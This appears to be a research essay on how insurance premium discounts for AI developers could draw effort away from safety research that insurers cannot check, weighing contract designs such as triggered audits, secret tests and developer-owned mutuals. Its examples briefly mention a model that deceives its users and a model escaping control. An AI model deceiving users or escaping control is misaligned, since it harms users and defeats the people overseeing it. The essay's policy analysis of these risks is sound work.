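Here the distortion is in which documents companies write. They have reason to record that they have a control, which can lower their premiums and help them in court, but not that the control failed, which can only hurt them. An AI developer has the same incentive when a researcher finds that a model sometimes deceives its users. A memo explaining how it does this would help colleagues fix the problem, but it would also help anyone who later sued. If the developer's lawyers discourage such memos, it could lose some of its most useful research even if it moves no researchers to other teams.

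Against this evidence, the best cyber insurers have lower loss ratios than their competitors, which means that they pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims. That could be because their checks and advice prevent attacks. But take an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims, a loss ratio of 60 percent. It could reach 40 percent in any of these ways:

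| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Is any company safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a third of its customers' losses | $100 million | $40 million | 40% | Yes |
| Raises its prices by half and keeps its customers | $150 million | $60 million | 40% | No |
| Drops customers who pay $20 million and claim $28 million | $80 million | $32 million | 40% | No |

The insurer's results could also improve because it narrowed its cover or had a lucky year. To show that it had made anyone safer, it would need to compare attacks on similar companies with and without its help, including companies it turned away.

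### Insurers that judged companies but did not watch them

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders. The legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout this market. In *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), they found that underwriters tried to charge each company according to its risk and paid close attention to its culture and its managers' character, hidden qualities that an insurer could not write into a contract. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), they found that insurers did not monitor how the company was run once the policy began, and did not control its legal defense costs when a claim arose.

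Economic theory suggests that insurers would monitor managers, because insurers pay if managers misbehave. Baker and Griffith suggest that insurers don't because managers choose the insurance but shareholders pay for it, so managers have little reason to choose a policy that subjects them to monitoring.

Such insurers are unlikely to draw effort away from hidden work, because they set few visible tasks for a company to concentrate on. They also do little to protect hidden work, because they don't check during the policy whether the company behaves as its managers led them to expect. Frontier developers already buy this kind of insurance, and the executives who choose it often also decide how much safety research to fund and when to release a model.

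## How large could the distortion be for AI developers?

A company has no financial reason to spend more on earning a discount than the discount is worth. The money at stake in its premium therefore limits how much other work the discount can displace. Nobody has measured that displacement at an AI company, but a rough estimate needs only four numbers:

*hidden work displaced = premium × part of the premium that depends on visible work × extra spending on visible work per dollar at stake × share of that spending that comes out of hidden work*

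The result is in dollars a year. It excludes moral hazard, which comes from the insurance cover rather than the discount. It also doesn't show whether risk rises, because that depends on how much harm each kind of work prevents.

### The inputs

| Input | Value | Sourced or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for an agent vendor | $50 million | Sourced: the highest limit on today's dedicated AI policies |
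| Limit for a frontier developer that carries most of its own risk | $300 million | Sourced but disputed: OpenAI's reported cover |
| Limit for a frontier developer under a legal requirement | $20 billion | Assumed: the figure is one estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover |
| Yearly premium | 1 to 5 percent of the limit | Assumed |
| Part of the premium that depends on visible work | 25 to 40 percent | Sourced from medicine and nuclear power, assumed for AI |
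| Extra visible spending per dollar at stake | 50 cents to $1 | Assumed |
| Share that comes out of hidden work | 10 to 50 percent | Assumed |

Prices for other insurance are a rough guide to the premium. According to Trout, companies typically pay 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit for cyber cover, and 0.3 to 3 percent for cover against errors in technology services. AI insurers have fewer claims to price from and probably charge more, so 1 to 5 percent is a reasonable guess.

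The 25 percent is the largest discount that malpractice insurers gave anaesthesiologists. The 40 percent is roughly the largest difference in premium that nuclear insurers have based on engineering safety reports, according to Trout and colleagues. AI discounts could easily be smaller. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price a particular company's technical risk, and may instead base premiums on its sector and the scale of its operations, which safety work doesn't change. But the discounts could also be larger. Weil expects insurers to charge frontier developers extra wherever the risk is ambiguous, and thinks a developer could lower its premium fastest by making its risk easier for insurers to assess. Much of the premium would then depend on visible work.

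The third number, the spending response, depends on what the improvements cost. If a company starts with the cheapest improvement and each one after it costs steadily more, until the last only just pays for itself, the company spends about half of the discount it earns. If it has to buy a single certificate that costs almost as much as the discount, it spends nearly all of the discount.

The weakest input is the share of effort on visible measures that comes out of hidden work. The ratios from factories, clinics and schools range from no displacement to more than one for one, but nobody can convert their units into a developer's dollars. The share may also change as models do more of the work. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If models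 prepare the audits too, audits and research will compete less for people and more for computing power, and a developer with computing power to spare could do both.

### Three cases

| | Agent vendor, $50 million limit | Frontier developer, $300 million limit | Frontier developer, $20 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $500,000 to $2.5 million | $3 million to $15 million | $200 million to $1 billion |
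| Amount that depends on visible work | $125,000 to $1 million | $750,000 to $6 million | $50 million to $400 million |
| Extra spending on visible work | $62,500 to $1 million | $375,000 to $6 million | $25 million to $400 million |
| Hidden work displaced | $6,250 to $500,000 | $37,500 to $3 million | $2.5 million to $200 million |
| Hidden work displaced, with every input at the middle of its range | $110,000 | $660,000 | $44 million |

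The top of each range requires every input to be at its highest at once, which is unlikely.

**An agent vendor.** If an engineer costs the vendor $400,000 a year (an assumption), the middle estimate is about a quarter of one engineer's time. The vendor may not respond to the discount at all, because a certificate is all or nothing. If a certificate costs $150,000 in fees and staff time (also an assumption), the discount covers it unless the premium is near the bottom of its range. But if it takes five people half a year, as in the opening example, staff time alone costs $1 million, and even the largest discount would only just cover that. A vendor that wanted only the discount would decline that certificate and would not reassign any staff.

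A demanding certificate therefore also needs a large discount to make it worth earning, and vendors' discounts may grow. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they first build shared data and standards. At the same rates, a $2 billion limit would put $5 million to $40 million at stake.

For a frontier developer buying the insurance available today, the whole discount is tiny compared with its spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A discount of $750,000 would pay for 22 minutes of that, and a discount of $6 million for about three hours. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, the middle estimate of displaced safety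 work is equivalent to less than one researcher.

The $300 million figure is uncertain, because Semafor describes it as an upper estimate among conflicting reports. If OpenAI had half as much cover, every dollar figure in its column would halve.

A developer in this position also keeps most of its financial reason to do safety work that insurers cannot check. If a court ordered it to pay $20 billion, its insurers would pay $300 million and it would owe the remaining 98.5 percent. In December 2025, Trout thought a liability of that size could plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic. Anthropic has since become much richer. It has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so $20 billion would take about 15 percent of its money. But it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so it may not be free to spend all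 of that money on damages.

The largest technology companies can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A discount from a captive only moves money between the company's own accounts.

For a frontier developer that must hold $20 billion of cover, the discount is worth between one and eight days of Anthropic's computing. At $1 million per researcher, the middle estimate of displaced work is equivalent to 44 researchers. Whether that is a lot depends on the developer's safety budget, which is another assumption. At its first-half rate, Anthropic would spend about $18 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If a developer of that size spent an amount equal to 2 percent of this, or about $360 million, on hidden safety work, the displaced work would be 12 percent of that budget under the middle estimate and more than half under the highest. If it spent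 10 percent, the displaced work would be under 3 percent of the budget under the middle estimate.

Nobody has proposed exactly this requirement. Trout uses $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers could cover, and suggests that the law require about $2 billion or more, for named catastrophes only. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit for this cover, and Trout expects them to stop offering it much above $500 million. Beyond that, developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk. At those rates, with a $2 billion limit, $30 million to $80 million a year would depend on visible work. A mutual would probably charge less, since it returns its surplus to its members.

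With $20 billion of cover, moral hazard could easily matter more than the discount. A developer rich enough to pay a judgment that large would pass the loss to an insurer, so preventing it would save the developer only any part of the loss it still bore and any increase in its premium. If the developer could never have paid, the cover would reduce its incentive to take care by much less, because a judgment it could not pay would have given it little reason to take care anyway.

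### Sales and lawsuits

A certificate can also win customers, whose business may be worth more than the discount. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. If those customers also require a safety certificate, a vendor without one loses the sale. Suppose the vendor would make $1.2 million in profit on a $2 million contract. Losing that contract would cost it more than the largest discount in its case.

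The gap is wider for a frontier developer. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion. If a certificate affected 1 percent of those sales, it would be worth about $670 million in revenue, more than a hundred times the largest discount on $300 million of cover. The profit on those sales would be smaller, but probably still much larger than the discount.

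It is unclear how many buyers care about certificates. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which 60 percent of business leaders admitted slowing their use of AI for fear of errors and more than 90 percent wanted insurance designed for AI risks. That suggests businesses want reassurance, though they may not pay for it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk, is closer to a real test. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning shows that the company thinks an outside body's verdict could affect its sales, but it does not show that any sales were lost, and a government designation is much more serious than a missing certificate.

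Certificates may also help in court, and some legislators want to give them a formal role there. Under a family of proposals that Weil describes, the state would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether developers meet the safety outcomes the state has set. The proposals give developers different reasons to get certified:

| Measure | What certification does for a developer | Status |
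|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot, with up to five verifiers | Helps in court without fully shielding it from liability | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Would have earned it a shield from tort liability, the duty to pay for wrongful harm | Failed |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Nothing in court, but the largest developers would have to hire a verifier to audit them | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law |

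Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of a judgment as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, for an expected cost of $75 million a year. If presenting a safety certificate in court averts that judgment in one case out of five, the certificate saves the developer an expected $15 million a year, more than twice the largest discount on $300 million of cover. Complete protection from liability would save the full $75 million.

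Weil objects that a complete shield encourages developers to do whatever earns the shield instead of reducing risk by any cost-effective means. Under Connecticut's approach, the developer in the example would still expect to pay $60 million a year, so research that reduced the risk would save it money.

Weil also worries that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, who would then compete to be lenient. A lenient audit would take little staff time away from research. But combined with a liability shield, it could do more damage than a demanding audit, because the developer could escape liability by doing very little work.

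### What part of this is the insurer's doing?

To separate the insurer's effect from these others, we have to ask what the vendor would do without the discount. Suppose a certificate costs a vendor $400,000 and its insurer offers a $300,000 premium discount for getting it.

| Value of the certificate in sales and in court | Does the vendor get it without the discount? | Does it get it with the discount? | How much of the displacement does the discount cause? |
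|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | No | No | None, because there is none |
| $200,000 | No | Yes | All of it |
| $1 million | Yes | Yes | None |

The discount matters only in the middle row, where the other benefits are almost enough on their own. If big customers already insist on the certificate, or the law requires the audit, the vendor may well move researchers onto the audit, but the insurer's discount isn't the reason, and withdrawing it would not bring any research back.

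This reasoning applies to a certificate, which a company either has or lacks. An insurance discount that grows with each improvement in a test score could still shift some effort toward raising that score, even at a company that already had every certificate its customers wanted.

Insurers can have a larger effect when they require the certificate for cover and customers insist on insurance. The requirement then causes the displacement even if no insurer offers a discount, and the size of the premium is almost no guide to how much effort is displaced. A developer could need a $500,000 policy to make $50 million of sales.

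### If developers already neglect the work

All these estimates assume that developers do some safety work that insurers cannot check and that a reward could displace. Trout argues that competition has already led developers to neglect research on catastrophic risk. Competition encourages a company to stop its model inventing facts, because doing so attracts customers, but research into a rare disaster brings no reliable advantage over rivals, and any benefit may come years later. Start-ups also need to grow quickly to keep their investors, so falling behind seems a more urgent threat than a liability that may never arise.

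On this view, a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes would raise the total amount of safety work. Insurers would demand minimum precautions from every frontier developer, so none could gain an advantage by skipping them.

Trout's evidence of neglect is mixed. It includes reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. But those tests are visible work, so the reports support requiring tests more than they show that developers neglect hidden work. OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, is more relevant. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent thought that safety research should get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions,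 which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risk gets the least attention. A change of wording is weak support for that conclusion, and the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' spending.

The evidence also predates the pauses and safety projects of 2026, which suggest that at least some developers now do more for safety than competition alone would lead them to.

If the neglect is real, it limits the damage a reward can do. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on visible safety work and $20 million on hidden work, and an insurance requirement adds $100 million of visible work. Even if the developer then stopped all its hidden work, its total spending would rise from $60 million to $140 million. Under the worked model's condition, risk would rise only if each dollar of hidden work had prevented more than five times as much harm as each new dollar of visible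 work.

When few people study a danger, there is little work that insurers cannot check to lose, but losing any one project may do more harm because the first researchers often learn the most. If the $20 million paid for the only research on a danger that no test covers, another $100 million of testing would not replace it. The case for a requirement is stronger when the new work addresses the same dangers as the work it displaces.

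Another reason for optimism, according to Trout, is that an insurer might pay for some of the research itself. Developers neglect such research partly because rivals share the benefits, but if a mutual covered them all, those rivals would share the cost too. Trout expects such an insurer to support work on controlling untrustworthy agents, on tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly on interpretability, but not on speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' existing products. A mutual might also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does, and its projects would then compete with the members' own research for those engineers.

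Part of the benefit would not depend on safety work. Trout thinks that even crude pricing by the scale of a developer's operations could do some good by discouraging wide deployment. The effect might be weak, since a $1 billion premium would be about 1.5 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

### Which numbers matter most

The insurance limit affects the estimate most. It is 400 times as large in the $20 billion case as in the vendor's, so a law on compulsory cover would change the estimate far more than any insurer's choice of discount. Within each case, the premium rate and the share that comes out of hidden work can each change the estimate by a factor of five, the spending response by a factor of two, and the size of the discount by a factor of only 1.6.

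Better data could narrow estimates of the premium rate fairly soon. Trout and colleagues want regulators and Lloyd's to make insurers report how many policies explicitly cover AI, what premiums those policies bring in and how much is paid in claims. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at NIST, modelled on the one American aviation staff use to report safety problems. Those records would help insurers price cover, but they would not include the research a developer dropped.

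The size of the discount is the easiest input to measure, because a broker could ask several insurers to quote for the same vendor with and without a certificate. Bid records would show how often a vendor lost a sale because it had no certificate, and so whether the discount was likely to change its decision to get one.

The most uncertain input is the share of audit resources taken from safety work that insurers cannot check, and only developers have the data to estimate it. Their project records would have to show where the people and money for each audit came from, both at companies whose insurance discount changed and at companies whose discount stayed the same.

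## Which contract designs would protect hidden safety work?

An insurer can change its contract without first measuring how much research its discounts displace. It can make the developer pay for more of its own accidents, so that the developer saves money by doing any work that prevents them, or it can bring in people who can judge the research. Few designs suit both start-ups and frontier developers, or both small losses, such as a mistaken refund, and catastrophes.

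### Smaller discounts and larger retained losses

The simplest change is to cut the discount to the insurer's share of the net fall in losses, which is the best level in the worked model. This limits displacement but does not reduce moral hazard. In the example, where the insurer pays half of any loss, hidden work reaches only 2.67 units even with no discount. If the insurer instead pays a quarter of any loss and sets the best discount for that share, hidden work rises to 3.83 units.

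Requiring a developer to pay a percentage of every loss is better than a deductible at encouraging research that prevents catastrophes, though a deductible is better at preventing everyday failures. A developer with a $20 million deductible pays $20 million whether the loss is $20 million or $1 billion, so it saves the same amount by preventing either. If it paid a fifth of every loss instead, it would pay $4 million of the smaller loss and $200 million of the larger.

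A firm cannot bear a retained loss larger than it can pay. A start-up with $30 million would lose everything in a $1 billion accident whether it owed 3 percent of the loss or 20 percent, so the higher share would give it no extra reason to take care. The higher share would also leave victims with less money, because the insurer would pay less and the start-up couldn't make up the difference. Weil, who supports compulsory insurance, says insurance improves safety only if policyholders share the cost and insurers hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

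Even a rich developer may not respond as the model predicts. Trout cites experiments in which insurance made people less careful, but the effect was smaller for very rare risks, perhaps because people hardly thought about them. Managers may likewise ignore a one-in-a-thousand disaster whether an insurer or their own company would pay for it.

Larger retained losses also leave the insurer with less at stake, and so less reason to look closely. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Studies of pollution insurance are consistent with this. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for catastrophes such as leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer.

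### Premiums that follow the claims record

Experience rating sets a policyholder's premium by its own past claims. Suppose a developer whose insurance covers half its losses knows that each claim will raise its later premiums by a total of 40 percent of what the insurer paid. On a $10 million loss, the developer pays $5 million at once and $2 million through higher premiums, so it bears 70 percent of the loss rather than 50 percent. In the worked model, with no discount, this larger share raises hidden work from 2.67 units to 3.73. The insurer doesn't need to know whether a filter or a research finding prevented an accident.

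The price rise has to fall on the company that had the claim. Cyber insurers raised premiums quickly after heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, but Trout points out that accurate prices for the whole market don't show that each customer pays the right price. If a hundred vendors shared the cost of one vendor's claim equally, that vendor would bear only 1 percent of it. A vendor could also escape a bad record by changing insurers, unless insurers shared their claims data.

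Claims that arrive late weaken the incentive further. Many policies are "claims-made", meaning they pay only for claims that customers or victims bring during the policy period. An insurer that sells such a policy for one year has little reason to reward research that prevents a lawsuit five years later.

Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, works worst for disasters that have not happened. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing one each year has a 90 percent chance of a clean record over ten years, while a developer ten times safer has a 99 percent chance. An insurer can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean decade about which of the two it is covering.

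Insurers could price such disasters before they occur. The US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Trout's case studies suggest that such exercises help. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses on policies that covered business interruption.

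But a scenario mainly helps insurers decide how much to charge the industry as a whole. Suppose an insurer uses one to estimate that an escaped model could cause $10 billion in damage. To charge a careful developer less than a careless one, the insurer still has to estimate how likely each developer's model is to escape, which depends partly on research it can't judge.

Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when a developer's conduct nearly caused a catastrophe. If an escaped model did $10 million of damage but had a 1 percent chance of doing $50 billion, the punitive damages would be about $500 million. That would give developers a reason to prevent disasters too large for them to pay for, and would give insurers a record of near misses to learn from. But courts would have to estimate that probability, and a developer that found such a near miss in its own logs could avoid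 about $500 million in damages by not reporting it. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about this approach, since limiting punitive damages would make the risk easier to insure.

### Tests that the developer cannot predict

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would choose. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when the benefits of this kind of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

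Suppose the refund vendor has ten weeks of an engineer's time. Each week spent reducing invented answers improves one test result enough to take $10,000 off the premium, and each week spent on resisting hidden instructions does the same for a second test. If the insurer announces that only the first test will count, the vendor spends all ten weeks on invented answers. If the insurer will instead choose the test by coin toss after the work is done, the vendor can put all ten weeks into one test and save either $100,000 or nothing, or split them equally and save $50,000 for certain. The average saving is the same, so a vendor that dislikes risk will split its time.

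In the general model, the principal pays by one of two formulas, each with a 50 percent chance:

*α + βx₁ + kβx₂* or *α + βx₂ + kβx₁*

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are the results on the two tasks, *α* is a fixed payment, *β* is the rate for the favoured task, and *k* is the fraction of that rate paid for the other task. In the vendor's case *k* is zero. A lower *k* makes the agent's pay depend more on the draw, so the agent divides its effort more evenly but bears more risk.

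Secrecy helps because the agent knows which task it finds easier and the principal does not. Ederer and colleagues show that random formulas can get agents with opposite preferences all to work on both tasks, while a published formula of this simple kind, or even a choice of several, cannot. Random formulas beat the best published ones when agents have only a slight preference between tasks, dislike risk strongly, and work on tasks worth much more together than apart. It also helps if luck has little effect on the results. Random formulas do worse if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, or if the agent hardly minds risk.

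A frontier developer would hardly mind a gamble over $100,000, so it would put its effort into whichever test was easier to improve, just as it would if both counted equally. Secret tests therefore suit small agent vendors better, although these vendors are also least able to afford an unpredictable premium.

An insurer that can choose from many tests can also save money by running only a few. Ederer and colleagues find that basing rewards on a smaller random selection has much the same effect as lowering *k*. They also consider a principal who picks the formula after seeing the results. This balances effort even better and exposes the agent to less risk, because an agent that neglects one task can expect the principal to base the reward on that task. An underwriter who decides at renewal which results to emphasize does something similar.

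Keeping tests secret could conflict with insurance regulation because, as Weil notes, insurers file their rates with state regulators. An insurer could avoid this conflict by filing the full list of possible tests and the odds of each, and keeping secret only which ones are drawn.

Tests that change are also harder to game, so a vendor may have to research why its agent fails. If the crash-test institute had chosen at random which side of the car to hit, carmakers might have strengthened both from the start. But choosing at random between two tests does not protect work that neither test measures. It could displace more of that work, because the vendor has to prepare for two tests instead of one.

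### An audit that good results trigger

An insurer could also use success on visible work to decide when to audit and reward hidden work. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposes auditing the less tangible task only when the agent does well on the more visible one. The agent gains from the audit if it has done both kinds of work and loses if it has neglected the hidden kind.

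Suppose a developer can prepare for an attack test, do interpretability research, both or neither. Preparation costs $100,000 and raises its chance of passing the test from 40 to 80 percent. The research costs $200,000, and doing both adds another $100,000 because the two compete for staff. Under an ordinary contract, passing the test earns a $300,000 discount.

Under the alternative contract, a pass does not lower the premium by itself, but it leads to an audit of the research by specialists. A favourable verdict lowers the premium by $1 million, and an unfavourable one raises it by $500,000. The specialists approve serious research 80 percent of the time and neglected research 20 percent of the time.

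| What the developer does | Cost | Average net gain, discount for passing | Average net gain, audit after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $120,000 | −$80,000 |
| Prepares for the test only | $100,000 | $140,000 | −$260,000 |
| Research only | $200,000 | −$80,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $400,000 | −$160,000 | $160,000 |

The developer skips the research under the ordinary discount, but with the audit it both prepares for the test and does the research. The two kinds of work still compete for staff, though under the audit contract each earns the developer more if it also does the other. Research is worth $360,000 to a developer that has not prepared for the test and $720,000 to one that has, because a prepared developer is more likely to reach the audit.

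The design depends heavily on how accurately the specialists judge research. If they approved serious research 60 percent of the time and neglected research 40 percent of the time, the developer would do best by doing neither. The penalty also gives a developer with weak research a reason to fail the test on purpose, since failing avoids an audit.

*Environmental Auditing in Management Systems and Public Policy*, an earlier paper by Gabel and Sinclair-Desgagné, found that pay should vary more after an audit than when there has been none. The example follows that pattern, since the premium stays the same if the developer fails the test and can change by as much as $1 million if it passes.

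The audit makes the developer's premium uncertain, so the developer's attitude to risk matters. Sinclair-Desgagné's result requires the agent's "absolute prudence" to be more than three times its "absolute risk aversion". Roughly, this means the agent minds risk much less as it gets richer. For the common utility function *w^(1−γ)/(1−γ)*, where *w* is wealth, prudence is *(γ + 1)/w* and risk aversion is *γ/w*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is below ½. An agent with such a low *γ* only mildly dislikes risk. Frontier developers probably meet this condition, so triggered audits probably suit them better than secret tests do.

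Someone other than the insurer could carry out the audit. *Incentives in Common Agency* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2001) extends the scheme to two principals who want different things from the same agent. An insurer could reward developers for passing the attack test, while a regulator or a large customer audited the research of those that passed. The two would have to agree in advance on who checks what, and the auditor would need to see the test results. This is all theory, though Sinclair-Desgagné suggests uses in corporate compliance and the management of innovation.

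Real audits can also displace effort. After auditors examined the purchases of public bodies in Chile, officials used fewer auctions and gave more contracts directly to suppliers, according to a Cato Institute research summary, although the purchasing rules that the audits enforced were meant to do the opposite. Competition fell, and prices rose for some products. The study attributes the shift to differences in the audit procedures for the two ways of buying. If specialists examined interpretability research more strictly than monitoring work, a developer might likewise move staff to monitoring, whether or not they were more useful there.

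### Evaluators who can see the research

Evaluators with deep access could help solve the problem of proof. A judge can't decide whether a developer did "good interpretability research", but can easily establish whether a named panel of evaluators rated it as good. The insurer could therefore make the premium depend on the panel's rating. If the panel returned during the year, the developer would also have a reason to continue the research after signing the policy.

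American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that covers nuclear plants' liability to the public, works much like this. Trout reports that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums using an engineering rating based on those inspections. The outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 could play a similar role for AI, but they would have to report to insurers as well as OpenAI.

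It is unclear whether enough people know how to do this work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can agree to build and release models within limits that outsiders can verify and audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, is less confident. It says the audits in one proposed framework depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and will take years to develop. Both could be right, because an auditor can check that a developer respected a limit on computing power before anyone agrees on how to grade its research.

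Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), would have developers tell the federal government every quarter how far they have automated AI research and how well people oversee it. They would report any material change within four business days. An official could then notice a decline in oversight months before an insurer would at the annual renewal. But the reports would centre on "auditable metrics", which would give developers a new set of proxies to satisfy. The reports would also be confidential, so insurers might never see them. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models. Governments could share a summary of these reports in the same way.

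Close evaluation also costs too much for most policies. If a panel charged $1 million a year, its fee would equal 7 to 33 percent of the premium on $300 million of cover, at the rates assumed earlier. For an agent vendor with a $50 million limit, the fee could be twice the premium. The panel would also recruit from the small group of people who can do the research, so a laboratory could lose interpretability researchers to its own evaluators and do less hidden safety work.

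Evaluators can be lenient as well as scarce. Weil proposes that insurers choose and pay them, because an insurer loses money if its evaluators are wrong. He gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed from 1894 to test electrical equipment. This arrangement should keep evaluators honest about the losses an insurer would pay for. But Weil accepts that when a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, the insurer has no more at stake than any paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones.

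### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Developers could also insure one another through a mutual. America's first fire mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged its members to build in brick, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. All three work for AIUC, so they stand to gain if AI insurance grows.

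Suppose four developers own equal shares of a mutual insurer that pays the whole of a member's $2 billion loss. As an owner, the member that caused the loss still bears $500 million of it, so it keeps a quarter of its incentive to take care. The other three bear the remaining $1.5 billion, which gives them a strong reason to find out how careful that member is, and unlike an ordinary insurer, they employ people who can judge its research. With 40 members, each would bear only 2.5 percent of its own losses, so the small number of frontier developers is an advantage here.

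The nuclear industry has the closest precedent. Its mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspection body that operators set up after Three Mile Island. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A premium discount could hardly have had the same effect, and the institute didn't need a contract that defined good management.

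Federal law also gives nuclear plant operators a financial reason to watch one another. After an accident, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. The industry as a whole then pays up to about $13 billion more, and operators must contribute for every licensed reactor, wherever the accident happened. The government covers costs beyond that. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which every frontier developer would owe part of the damages for a catastrophe caused by any one of them.

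Trout says scholars agree that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers with outside shareholders, and that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Selection may explain some of that record, since companies that already trust one another are more likely to form a mutual and to share what they know. Nuclear operators also had a regulator watching them and a recent accident that frightened the public. Trout counts peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation among the conditions that made their self-regulation work.

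AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did, since most utilities sold electricity in their own territories. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's interpretability research might learn things that would help OpenAI build its next model. Anthropic would therefore have commercial reasons to show visitors as little as possible, especially of its most valuable research. But there may be few qualified inspectors outside the competing firms. A Lawfare article on sharing liability among AI firms points out that the leading ones generally have more expertise than the officials who oversee them.

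Members might also go easy on one another, because a company that gives a rival a bad review one year can expect that rival to review it the next. The mutual could limit this by buying reinsurance from outside companies, which would lose money if reviews were too lenient, or by giving reviewers the right to take their warnings to a regulator, as the nuclear institute did.

Collusion over standards would be harder to detect. Under a negligence rule, courts in practice compare a company's conduct with what is normal in its industry. If one member finds a better way to contain its models and shares it, courts may start to expect that method of every member, and the mutual could have to pay more claims. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer in this position would make sure everyone met the existing standard but would have little interest in research that raised it. It might even oppose members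 who wanted to raise it. Strict liability largely removes this problem, because members pay for the harm they cause even if they followed the industry's usual practice.

Developers may not form a mutual without pressure. Trout would bar them from using captive insurers to meet a legal insurance requirement. They could instead found a mutual or buy cover from a pool that the government forces insurers to create. Trout expects the pool to do less than a mutual to prevent losses.

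### Paying for the work directly

Insurers could fund hidden safety work directly instead of rewarding it through premiums. For example, they could pay for interpretability research at a university or an independent institute, where nobody would move the researchers onto an audit. But their rivals would benefit too. If one insurer spends $5 million on making a developer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that developer a lower price the next year. Trout cites studies consistent with this, including one of Swiss housing insurance, which found that insurers with a monopoly invest more in prevention. Competing insurers would probably have to pay through a joint body, as they do for crash tests.

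The state could pay for hidden safety work instead, but a grant to a developer might only replace the developer's own spending. A developer that spends $20 million a year on hidden research and gets a $10 million grant for it could cut its own spending to $10 million and leave the total unchanged. Grants to outside researchers are less likely to have this effect, but those researchers may not get the access to models that the best work requires.

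Trout and colleagues suggest that a government that agreed to cover the largest losses could require security measures, disclosure and contributions to the cost in return. They note that the American nuclear programme has brought the government a modest net income, while the terrorism programme, which they call a straight subsidy, shows some signs of moral hazard. Trout expects the worst results from compensation funds that charge everyone the same rate, such as the oil spill fund financed by a tax on each barrel, because being careful does not lower what a company pays.

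Delaying a release is the hardest kind of hidden work to reward, and a legal rule may work better than any payment. If the law required every frontier developer to wait 60 days between finishing a model and releasing it, the insurer would not have to estimate how much harm the wait prevented. A careful developer would also lose less ground to its rivals, because they would have to wait too.

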